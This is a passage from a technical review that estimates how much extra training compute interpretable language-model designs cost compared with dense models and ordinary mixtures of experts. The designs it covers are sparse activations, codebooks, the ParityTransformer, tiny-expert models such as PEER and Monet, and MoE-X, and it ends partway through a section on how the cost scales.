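Circuits from dense models can be misleading as well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that imitates a dense model's layers using sparse features. In a toy model whose workings were known, the tool could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. The agreement circuits may be less prone to this kind of error, because ranking neurons by their effects leaves less room to choose a convenient combination than optimising the whole circuit for the right answer does. Drori expects a related attribution method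 to be more faithful for the same reason, but hasn't tested this.

### Which orderings survive

The following table compares three choices a designer might make. "Better" means easier to interpret.

| Measure | Sparse instead of dense | Lower L0, same total weights | More total weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges per circuit | Better | Better | Better |
| Nodes per circuit | Better on two tasks, mixed on a third | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
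| Weights with a robust description | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ease of binarising activations | No clear comparison | Worse | Usually better |

The advantage of sparse models over dense ones has the broadest support, since it appears in both circuits and individual weights. However, only the edge count comes from models known to have similar losses, and none of these measures comes with a strong test of faithfulness. The size of the advantage also doesn't carry over from one measure to another, so having circuits 16 times smaller doesn't imply that a model is 16 times more interpretable.

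Sparse models with lower L0 do better on one of the two measures used to compare them by L0 and worse on the other, while wider models generally do better on both. Spending compute on a wider model is therefore a more dependable way to gain interpretability than accepting the higher loss that comes from removing weights.

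## What do activation-sparse networks and sparse bottlenecks cost?

Limiting how many neurons or features can be active at once seems to require much less extra compute than removing most of a model's weights. The weight matrices stay dense, which suits GPUs. Published estimates of the training compute needed range from almost the same as for an ordinary model to about 14 times as much, compared with 100 to 1,000 times as much when most weights are removed. The lowest estimate comes from a design whose limit was easy to get around.

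### Early attempts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the nonlinear step in each neuron. Their version, SoLU, is

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives every neuron in the layer a positive share, and the largest inputs get most of the total. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature that strongly activates one neuron therefore remains, but a feature spread thinly over many neurons shrinks.

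By itself, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Matching an ordinary model would therefore take about 1.4 to 2 times the compute at a fixed number of training tokens. Adding a normalisation step called LayerNorm removed this performance loss. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the models then performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower. In models with up to 40 layers, human raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

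The LayerNorm also lets the model undo much of the restriction. Its output stays the same if all its inputs shrink by the same factor, so it can restore the features that SoLU made faint. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This informal check suggests that polysemantic activity had moved into weak activations. The raters would have missed it because they saw only text that activated each neuron strongly. Elhage and colleagues later noted that they had become more pessimistic about this way of measuring interpretability. The multiplier of 1.4 to 2 is therefore probably a better guide to the cost of reducing superposition than the multiplier of 1.

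*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) used a stricter limit. It replaced a layer's output with the sum of the few most similar codes, which are vectors from a learned list. Each code is either on or off, so weak activations can't carry extra information. The table shows losses on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| 410 million, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 |
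| 160 million, no codebooks | 2.72 |
| 410 million, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 |
| 410 million, 100 codes per feed-forward layer | 3.03 |

With 8 codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model was slightly worse than an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues studied the interpretability of this version, so we don't have the same evidence for the version with 64 codes, which had a lower loss. Splitting each feed-forward layer's output into 16 groups with 64 codes each reduced the loss to 2.57 but required many more active codes.

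We can't calculate a training multiplier from these losses because the researchers fine-tuned a finished model. When they started from random weights, next-token accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, but that model was trained only for the length of the short fine-tuning run. Codebooks also slowed the 410-million-parameter version from 14.8 tokens per second to 7.2 with a fast search method, and to 4.6 when it compared every code.

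### Paying for sparsity with width

A wider layer can make up for having fewer active neurons. To measure how much wider it has to be, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) has $256M$ neurons, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 64. In the sparse models, a gate keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with $K$ equal to 8, 16, 32 or 64; the dense models have no gate. Every model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens.

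The validation losses roughly follow

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

Suppose we reduce $K$ from 64 to 8 and want to keep the loss the same. The factor $K^{-0.015}$ grows by $8^{0.015}$, so $M^{0.038}$ has to grow by the same amount:

$$\frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}}} = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The layer needs 2.3 times as many neurons, and the fraction active on each token falls about 18-fold.

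A sparse model needs more width than a dense one to reach the same loss. The main sparse model, with $M=32$ and $K=8$, has 8,192 neurons per layer and a loss of 1.466. The dense model with the same loss has $M=4$, or 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model has eight times as many. Widths in the grid double at each step, so if this dense model was only the closest match, an exact match could give a ratio anywhere from about 6 to 11.

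In return, the neurons are much easier to describe. AutoInterp measures this with a language model, here GPT-4o-mini. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the model writes a description based on passages that strongly activate the neuron. It then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron; 10 of them do. The score is the average accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

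| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M=4$, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M=32$, $K=8$ | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe 0.866 as a 43% improvement over 0.605. Guessing scores 0.5, so the margin above guessing grows from 0.105 to 0.366, or about 3.5-fold. Widening a dense model to the same size improves the score much less, so most of the gain comes from the gate.

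AutoInterp also samples active passages in proportion to activation strength, so it gives little weight to weak activations. This matters less than it did for SoLU, because the gate sets all but eight activations to exactly zero, but it can still hide some messiness in what a neuron responds to. For example, one neuron that mainly responds to "good" and "great" also responds weakly to "sure" and "fun".

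The researchers also tested why a dense layer is harder to read by training one with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron ended up combining roughly 150 sparse ones, as superposition predicts. This makes the need for a much wider layer less surprising.

They also found small circuits in the sparse model. In 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the right word at 95% or more of its original probability, and the median was 12. They don't report circuits for the loss-matched dense model, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to the extra width.

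### What eight times the neurons costs in compute

Each feed-forward layer here has two weight matrices. As in any activation-sparse layer, the first has to run in full to find the active neurons, but the second writes the results back to the residual stream and only has to run for the eight active neurons.

The following table counts multiplications per token in one layer.

| Count | Dense, 1,024 neurons | Sparse, 8 of 8,192 active | Ratio |
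|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model, no skipping | 0.52 million | 4.19 million | 8 |
| Running the model, skipping inactive neurons | 0.52 million | 2.10 million | 4 |
| Training, no skipping | 1.57 million | 12.58 million | 8 |
| Training, skipping inactive neurons | 1.57 million | 2.11 million | 1.3 |
| Running the model, counting only active neurons' weights | 0.52 million | 0.004 million | 1/128 |

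Skipping inactive neurons could benefit training more than inference. A neuron that is inactive on a token doesn't affect the output, so its weights need no gradient for that token. This is an advantage over the weight-sparse method, which needs gradients even for zero weights. But the table assumes perfect kernels, and Cetin and colleagues' actual kernels sped up training by only about 20%.

Attention takes the same amount of compute in both models, so the overall difference is less than eightfold. If no multiplications are skipped, the sparse model's five layers need about 5.7 times as many as the dense model's. Although both models trained on the same number of tokens, 5.7 is not necessarily the compute multiplier.

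This would probably be far too low, because the dense baseline is inefficient. It has about 4 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary matrices, and trained on over 1,000 tokens per parameter. A larger dense model could probably have reached the same loss with much less training. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints of every model from each tenth of its training run, so anyone could check when the wider dense models first reached a loss of 1.466. Even this check would overestimate the compute they need, because their learning rates were still falling at that point.

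### How far to trust the width formula

The formula has an $R^2$ of 0.944, but this is weak evidence that it captures the effect of $K$ well. Width accounts for about 95% of the variation in loss that the formula predicts across the 28 sparse models, so a formula could fit these models well while being quite wrong about sparsity.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main sparse model, which is 0.025 nats too low. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 at that width should raise the loss by only 0.044 nats, so the formula's error is more than half as large as the effect. If the formula is right for $K=64$, the measured loss implies that the sparser model needs 3.6 times the width rather than 2.3 times.

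Combining the extremes of the published confidence intervals for the two exponents gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.0 times the width. This range leaves out some uncertainty because all the models used the same random seed and data order, and nobody knows how much the losses would change in a second set of runs.

It is also unclear how the fit treats dense models, which have no value of $K$. Korznikov and colleagues compare its predictions with all 35 models but don't say what value they used for the dense ones. If we count all 1,024 neurons of the dense $M=4$ model as active, the formula predicts that a model with $K=8$ needs 6.8 times the width, which is close to the eightfold difference they found.

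Dead neurons, which count towards $M$ but almost never activate, may distort the results for the widest, sparsest models. Even though the researchers reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, dead neurons made up 3.5% of the main sparse model, 15.7% of the model with $M=64$ and $K=16$, and 22.9% of the model with $M=64$ and $K=8$. Better training might therefore reduce the capability loss. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a related design that starts dense and introduces the limit gradually, which worked well in its experiments.

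The formula also has no floor. Adding the same floor for every model might not change the tradeoff between $M$ and $K$ much. A separate floor for each level of sparsity would matter more, because then no amount of width could fully make up for a small $K$.

Something similar happened with sparse autoencoders, according to *The Geometric Wall* (2026). Researchers first fitted their reconstruction error with a power law that had no floor, but tests over a wider range of sizes revealed a floor that depended on the number of active features. Extra width also helped more when more features were active. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise uses a law for mixture-of-experts models with separate terms for sparsity and for its interaction with model size. If Sparse Transformers behave the same way, the width needed to offset sparsity will grow faster at small $K$ than the formula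 predicts.

These results all come from experiments on simple children's stories. More varied text contains many more rare features, and nobody has tested whether the same exponents apply to it.

### Searching a wide layer cheaply

Korznikov and colleagues argue that extra width may be practical because mixture-of-experts models already use 8 to 64 times the usual width without a proportional increase in compute. But those models choose between whole experts. A gate that selects individual neurons has to score every neuron, and this scoring becomes the main use of compute in a very wide layer.

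Mack and colleagues designed the ParityTransformer to avoid this. Before each feed-forward layer, a sparse bottleneck approximates the incoming vector as a weighted sum of a few features. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each bottleneck has 32,768 features, of which 48 are active per token. The feed-forward layer receives only this sum, so anything the active features leave out can't affect its output. However, the layer's own neurons are still dense, attention has no bottleneck, and the residual stream carries information past the bottleneck to later layers. Much less of the network is sparse than in a weight-sparse transformer.

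A learned list of this size would add about 3.2 billion parameters to a model that otherwise has 1.3 billion. Each feature needs a direction with 2,048 coordinates, so each of the 24 layers would need 67 million numbers for the list and another 67 million for scoring the features.

Mack and colleagues instead compute each direction from the feature's index number. They write the index in binary and assign a fixed set of bit positions to each coordinate. All coordinates have the same magnitude, and a coordinate is positive if the index has an even number of ones in its assigned positions and negative if the number is odd. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and third bits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate that uses the first and second bits is negative because only one of them is.

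The bit positions for all 2,048 coordinates fit in a table of 2,048 by 22 bits, which is small enough for the GPU's fastest memory. Mack and colleagues chose the positions using the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is at most about 0.045). The first 2,048 features are simpler, since each is one channel of the residual stream.

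The directions are fixed before training, so the model has to organise its features around them. Mack and colleagues hypothesise that any set of nearly perpendicular directions would produce interpretable features. They don't compare their model's loss with that of a model that learns its directions, so we don't know whether fixing the directions makes training less efficient.

The bottleneck then searches for active features in stages. In the three-level version of the 205-million-parameter model, it first keeps the 16 channels with the largest values. Each has 256 "children" at the next level, so it scores 4,096 candidates and keeps 32. These have 256 children each, so it scores another 8,192 and keeps 64. It therefore scores about 12,000 of the 131,072 candidates, and may miss a good match if it didn't keep the match's parent.

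Children of different parents have the same pattern of sign changes, so the GPU can score them with a dense matrix multiplication. The table shows training time per token relative to a dense model.

| Model | ParityTransformer | Learned directions, scoring every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 1.47 | 4.62 |
| 205 million, three levels | 2.06 | 16.4 |
| 1.3 billion, two levels | 1.22 | 3.15 |
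| 1.3 billion, three levels | 1.55 | Ran out of memory |

### Where the estimate of 8 to 14 comes from

Most of the extra GPU time needed to train a ParityTransformer comes from needing more text. Mack and colleagues trained each one on 20 billion tokens. Dense models came within 1% of the same loss after 2.13 billion tokens at the smaller size and 3.0 billion at the larger one, so the ParityTransformers used 9.4 and 6.7 times as many tokens. Multiplying these ratios by the relative time per token gives the relative GPU time.

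| Trained model | Token ratio | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.1 |
| 205 million, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 205 million, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19.3 |

Mack and colleagues estimate a cost of 8 to 14 times at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. The lower end matches the model they trained at that scale, but the upper end is harder to explain. They may have multiplied that model's token ratio of 6.7 by 2.1, the time per token of the smaller three-level model, to get 14. Using the time measured for a three-level model at 1.3 billion parameters would give about 10, but they report no loss for such a model. The smaller three-level model, which they did train, comes out at 19, above the reported range.

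### Checking the dense baselines

The larger dense baseline was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, whereas reaching a similar loss with the least compute takes about 24 under the Chinchilla fit. Such an inefficient baseline makes the ParityTransformer look more compute-efficient than it is.

The earlier correction factor of about 1.5 raises the estimate from 8.1 to about 12. The dense model's loss was also 0.020 nats higher than the ParityTransformer's, and a dense model would need roughly 12% more compute to close this gap, which lowers the estimate to about 11. The same calculation gives about 13 for the version with auxiliary losses, which was used for most of the interpretability results at this size. The exact numbers depend on a fit to different text and on the assumption that a smaller dense model would use the GPU just as efficiently.

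The smaller baseline is close to the right size, at about 10 tokens per parameter, and the same correction changes its result by only about 4%. Its problem is that training stopped before the learning rate began to fall. Mack and colleagues planned a run of 10 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling over the last 40%, but stopped after 2.13 billion.

The large dense model's unfinished run needed about 2.3 times as many tokens as the run that completed its schedule. A similar saving for the small model would raise its token ratio from 9.4 to about 21, and the total cost of the two-level ParityTransformer from about 14 to 31. This is only a guess, but it shows why the drop from 9.4 to 6.7 isn't good evidence that the cost falls with model size.

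The performance gap could also be smaller than these figures, because the ParityTransformer is a new and less well-tuned design. The large ParityTransformer trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, which would be sensible for a dense model but may not be best for this architecture. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model at several sizes, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each. This should be affordable, since one large ParityTransformer run cost about $640.

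### What the extra compute buys

A dense model with a sparse autoencoder is a natural alternative to the ParityTransformer, because the autoencoder also provides sparse features and doesn't affect the model's loss. The ParityTransformer did better on several tests. Its features were slightly better at identifying concepts in text and showed almost no absorption, a problem in which a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific one activates instead.

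In another test, the researchers edited a few features to change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the dense model with an autoencoder on all three tasks. Some of this advantage may come from how edits were counted. A single edit in the ParityTransformer could replace one active feature with another, which would take two edits in the autoencoder because each edit there changed the value of only one feature.

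The ParityTransformer also did better than the dense model when the researchers steered each model's writing towards a chosen topic. Its highest topic score was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 for the dense model, so both effects were weak. Its writing also stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at one, having found that this worked best for each.

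The ParityTransformer did worse than both kinds of autoencoder on automated interpretability, a test similar to AutoInterp. This result also matters for the Sparse Transformer, because Korznikov and colleagues compared its AutoInterp score of 0.866 with those of dense models' ordinary neurons. An autoencoder trained on their loss-matched dense model might have matched that score without making the model eight times as wide.

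Training autoencoders takes compute too. Mack and colleagues spent about 64 GPU hours on their autoencoder baselines and 160 on each large ParityTransformer. At the measured speeds, the 3.0-billion-token dense run would take only about 20 hours, less than the autoencoders meant to explain the dense model. Adding autoencoder training to the dense model's total would therefore considerably narrow its gap with the ParityTransformer.

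## Do models built from many tiny experts cost anything?

A mixture of experts takes less compute to widen, because its router selects groups of neurons and the computer can skip the rest. Models with hundreds of thousands of tiny experts roughly match dense models trained with similar compute, and some do better. But ordinary mixtures of experts already beat dense models, so a tiny-expert model that matches a dense one may still be giving up performance for interpretability. Compared with ordinary mixtures of experts, the one interpretable tiny-expert model with suitable published scores seems to need about twice the compute for the same performance.

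### How a layer can have a million experts

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) uses two numbers to describe a layer of experts. The expansion rate $E$ is the number of parameters in all the experts divided by the number in the dense layer they replace. Granularity $G$ is how many times smaller each expert is than that dense layer. The layer has $E \times G$ experts, and each token uses $G$ of them.

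For example, with an expansion rate of 64, a dense layer of 4,096 neurons could become 64 experts of 4,096 neurons with one active, or 512 experts of 512 neurons with eight active. Both versions store 64 times as many parameters as the dense layer but, apart from routing, use the same number on each token.

An ordinary router scores every expert, which is impractical with a million of them. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, avoids this with PEER, a layer of 1,048,576 experts that each consist of a single neuron. Every expert has a key, a list of numbers that the router compares with a query computed from the token. The keys come from pairing 1,024 possible first halves with 1,024 possible second halves. The router finds the best 16 experts in three steps:

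1. It splits the query in two and scores the first halves and second halves separately.
2. It keeps the best 16 of each, which gives 256 possible pairs.
3. It adds the two scores for each pair and keeps the best 16 pairs.

This shortcut never misses a better expert. If a key's first half isn't among the best 16, at least 16 other keys combine the same second half with a better first half, so the key can't be in the overall top 16. The search takes about a thousandth of the multiplications needed to score every key. PEER runs eight of these searches per token and so uses up to 128 neurons. Even with the shortcut, choosing the neurons takes more multiplications than running them, unless the keys have less than a thirty-second as many dimensions as the token's vector.

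"Mixture of A Million Experts" compared dense models, ordinary mixtures with 128 large experts, and PEER models, all trained with the same compute. Each sparse model had only one expert layer, in the middle of the network. The table shows the best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on C4, a collection of web text.

| Training operations | Dense | Ordinary mixture | PEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 23.84 | 21.41 | 20.63 |
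| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 18.31 | 17.12 | 16.45 |

If we interpolate between the two dense results, a dense model would need about 1.9 times the compute to match the smaller-budget PEER model, and about 1.6 times to match the ordinary mixture. Tiny experts therefore saved compute even compared with large ones. But He counted operations instead of time, and noted that an efficient implementation may need specialised kernels. He designed PEER for efficiency and didn't test whether its neurons were interpretable.

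### Monet's composed experts

PEER needs a lot of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Monet* that a million experts would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a typical width, or 103 billion across a model with 1.3 billion active parameters. Their own architecture, also called Monet, builds its experts from shared parts. In the horizontal version, each layer stores 512 first stages and 512 second stages, and each pairing of a first and second stage counts as an expert, for a total of 262,144 experts. The vertical version instead builds each expert from a left half and a right half.

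The number of experts is a little misleading because experts share neurons. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons, but a whole layer has only 8,192 different neurons. In the horizontal version, each neuron belongs to 512 experts, which differ only in how they use its output.

Monet also doesn't get the usual reduction in compute, because it runs every stored part on every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. Skipping them would be impractical with so many combinations. As a result, its forward pass takes about 8% more operations than the corresponding dense model's.

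Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models on 100 billion tokens each, with the same training settings. They compared models with similar total parameter counts, though the Monet models were 8–10% larger. The table shows average scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Parameters, dense and Monet | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
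|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 and 0.85 billion | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

Park and colleagues call Monet competitive, which is fair for the vertical version, but both versions score lower than the dense model at every size. Interpolating between the dense scores gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute Monet needs to match a dense model. The vertical 1.4-billion-parameter model does about as well as a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, so it needs about 1.3 times the compute. The horizontal one only matches the 0.77-billion dense model, so it needs about 1.8 times. For the largest models, the multipliers are similar, at 1.4 for vertical and 1.8 for horizontal. These estimates rely on benchmark averages instead of loss, and a gap of half a percentage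 point could easily be noise.

The interpretability evidence consists of examples and removal experiments. One expert responds to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area", and another responds to it in "Bayesian". In a version trained on code, Park and colleagues removed the experts whose routing strongly favoured one programming language. The share of problems the model solved within 100 attempts fell by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language, but by only 0.6 to 1.8 points on average in the others. JavaScript had the smallest drop, even though its removal involved the most experts (about 11% of the total). In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most correlated with toxic text reduced a standard toxicity score from 0.795 to 0.657 without lowering the benchmark average.

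These experiments show that groups of experts are tied to topics, which is useful for editing a model. They don't show that each expert responds to only one topic, because a group could be mostly about Python even if every expert in it also responded to other things. Park and colleagues found more collateral damage when they removed a subject's neurons from a dense model than when they removed its experts from Monet, but they removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject and only 2.2% of Monet's experts. They also acknowledge that they tested the experts' automatically generated descriptions only through examples.

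### A few large experts with sparse neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the experts large and made fewer of the neurons inside them active. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer and uses two on each token. It sets negative activations to zero, and its router favours experts that should have few active neurons. The router estimates that number without running every expert. It treats the inputs to an expert's $D$ neurons as normally distributed, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that it can calculate with little compute. The expected number of active neurons is then $D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

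Yang and colleagues trained small models, all with the same number of active parameters, on records of chess games. They used chess because the position on the board gives them known answers to test interpretability against. To measure coverage, they found the neuron that best predicts each property of the board and averaged these neurons' F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

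| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture achieves nearly all of the gain in coverage, although it was not designed for interpretability. Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction comes from setting negative activations to zero. This change alone raised the ordinary mixture's reconstruction score to 0.829 and cut its average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

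Both tiny-expert designs did worse than the dense model on interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that building keys from shared halves makes the experts' scores depend on each other and stops them from specialising independently, but they don't test this. Chess may also have too few distinct concepts to benefit from so many experts. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that smaller experts are automatically easier to interpret.

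The losses suggest that MoE-X's design does not reduce capability here. However, Yang and colleagues initialised the model from a trained dense one, so a full count of its compute would include that earlier training.

They also trained language models on about 33 billion tokens of web text. On a separate collection, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 and the dense model 22.83, but MoE-X used 180 million active parameters to the dense model's 124 million. The ordinary mixture of the same size as MoE-X reached 18.36, so MoE-X's loss was 0.056 nats higher. At the medium size, MoE-X's loss on the same text was 0.043 nats lower than the ordinary mixture's, though it did worse on two of the three other collections. On this evidence, any drop in performance from an ordinary mixture is small and inconsistent.

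### The choice of baseline

Whether an interpretable mixture needs extra compute can depend entirely on which model we compare it with. In an invented example, a dense model needs 300 units of compute to reach some loss, an ordinary mixture needs 100, and an interpretable mixture needs 200. The interpretable mixture needs less compute than the dense model, with a multiplier of 0.67, but twice as much as the ordinary mixture.

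To change baselines, multiply the cost relative to a dense model by the ordinary mixture's saving:

$$m_{\text{mixture}} = m_{\text{dense}} \times s$$

We can compare Monet with an ordinary mixture of experts because Park and colleagues also list a score for OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. After 100 billion tokens, OLMoE averaged 0.502, about what we would expect of a dense model with 2.2 billion parameters, or 1.7 times OLMoE's active count. Measured against OLMoE instead of a dense model, the vertical Monet's multiplier therefore rises from 1.3 to just over 2.

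This figure is very rough. OLMoE's developers trained it separately, on different text, and the score probably comes from an early checkpoint of a 5-trillion-token run, which would understate what a full 100-billion-token run could achieve. OLMoE also stores almost five times as many parameters as Monet, so someone who needs a model to fit in limited memory could reasonably prefer the dense comparison.

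Some researchers deliberately choose a dense baseline. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) aims for layers that are easier to interpret than dense ones at a similar parameter count and compute, and states that it doesn't try to improve on the capabilities of existing mixtures. Comparing against a dense layer shows whether the design can replace one, but a developer who would otherwise train an ordinary mixture needs a comparison against that mixture.

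The benefit also depends on the baseline. MoE-X's coverage on chess is 0.072 higher than the dense model's but only 0.004 higher than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model's. If ordinary mixture-of-experts models are already fairly interpretable, there is less reason to use a special design.

### Are experts single-purpose?

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixtures of experts would show less superposition than dense models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari and colleagues found that superposition in toy models fell as the router activated a smaller fraction of the experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same pattern in 12 full-scale language models.

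They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from 1 to 64 neurons. For each model, they reported the best result from any layer and, in mixtures, any expert. In mixtures, a single neuron was often almost enough to recognise a concept, whereas dense models usually needed several.

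OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total size and about seven times as many active parameters, so having more parameters doesn't fully explain the difference. Sparser routing also seemed to help. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%. The cleaner neurons are unlikely to result from a lack of capability, because most of the comparisons match active parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model usually predicts text better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

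But the test favours mixtures in two ways. A layer with 64 experts gets 64 chances to produce the best classifier, whereas a dense layer gets one. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it, so routing had already partly sorted the tokens. This sorting can inflate F1 scores if most of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept. A classifier that always answers yes scores 0.67 when half the tokens are examples, but 0.97 when 95% are. The results therefore show that mixtures often have a clean neuron for a chosen concept within one expert's share of the text, but not that most neurons are clean.

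Other work is less encouraging about whether whole experts specialise. *SD-MoE* (2026) compares the directions in which each expert's weight matrix has the largest effect. These directions were closely aligned across experts and mostly encoded syntax, which the paper interprets as weak specialisation. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that individual experts have several meanings and that the path a token takes through them is the better unit of analysis. Park and colleagues found no OLMoE experts that specialised in any of 14 academic subjects.

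Herbst and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for that last finding. They labelled hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting documents), rather than in broad subjects like biology. The overlap in weights is also compatible with their results, since experts could share a large syntactic component and still contain some readable neurons. Ordinary mixtures probably have more readable neurons than dense models, but the evidence that a whole expert has a single purpose is much weaker.

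### When smaller experts stop saving compute

Making experts smaller generally lowers the loss, at least before we count routing. Krajewski and colleagues trained over 100 models with between 129 million and 3.7 billion total parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L = c + \frac{a + g\,G^{-\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}} + b\,D^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the total number of parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other lower-case and Greek letters are constants. With their values of $g = 2.1$, $\gamma = 0.58$, $a = 18.1$ and $\alpha = 0.115$, we can work out how much larger a model with full-sized experts would have to be to match one with smaller experts on the same number of tokens.

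| Granularity | Experts per layer | Equivalent increase in model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 512 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.6 |

Raising granularity to 8 achieves most of the gain. The scaling law predicts little further gain above 16, the highest granularity tested, and designs like PEER and Monet are far outside the tested range. All the tested mixtures also had an expansion rate of 64. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that this scaling law doesn't treat active parameters as a separate variable, and proposes one that does.

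As experts get smaller, the extra time spent on routing eventually outweighs the benefit. Krajewski and colleagues timed a small model with 7 million active parameters on a GPU and found that the loss for a given training time was lowest at a granularity of 8 and higher at 16.

The turning point should depend on the model's width $d$. An ordinary router over $EG$ experts needs $dEG$ multiplications per token, and the active experts need about $8d^2$, so routing adds a fraction $EG/(8d)$ to the experts' computation. With 1,024 experts, this is 25% at a width of 512 but only 3% at a width of 4,096. Wider models can therefore use smaller experts for the same relative routing overhead. With a million experts, however, an ordinary router would need about 32 times as many multiplications as the experts even at a width of 4,096, which is why PEER needs product keys.

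The same law implies a much larger advantage for ordinary mixtures than the factor of 1.6 or 1.7 estimated above. Krajewski and colleagues calculate that a dense model would need 20 times the compute to match a well-proportioned mixture trained with $10^{20}$ operations, and over 40 times at $10^{25}$. If that is right, an interpretable mixture that only matches a dense model would need at least 20 times the compute to perform as well as the best ordinary mixture. Their largest runs used at most about $10^{20}$ operations, so the 20-fold figure is near the edge of their data, and the 40-fold figure is an extrapolation to about 100,000 times more compute.

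## Does the cost grow or shrink as models get larger?

Most interpretable language models so far have been small, and we can't reliably use their compute multipliers to predict those of larger models unless we know how the multiplier changes with scale. There is little evidence on this. The most thorough study comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. The study's fitted exponents imply that the cost falls as compute grows, but much of this fall probably comes from an overhead that affects the smallest models most.

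### Small differences in exponents

Suppose dense and sparse models follow power laws with the same floor:

$$L_d = E + k_d\,C^{-g_d}, \qquad L_s = E + k_s\,C^{-g_s}$$

Setting the losses equal and solving for the dense model's compute gives a multiplier that depends on the sparse model's compute $C$:

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{k_s}{k_d}\right)^{1/g_d} C^{\,1-g_s/g_d}$$

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. Otherwise it changes as follows.

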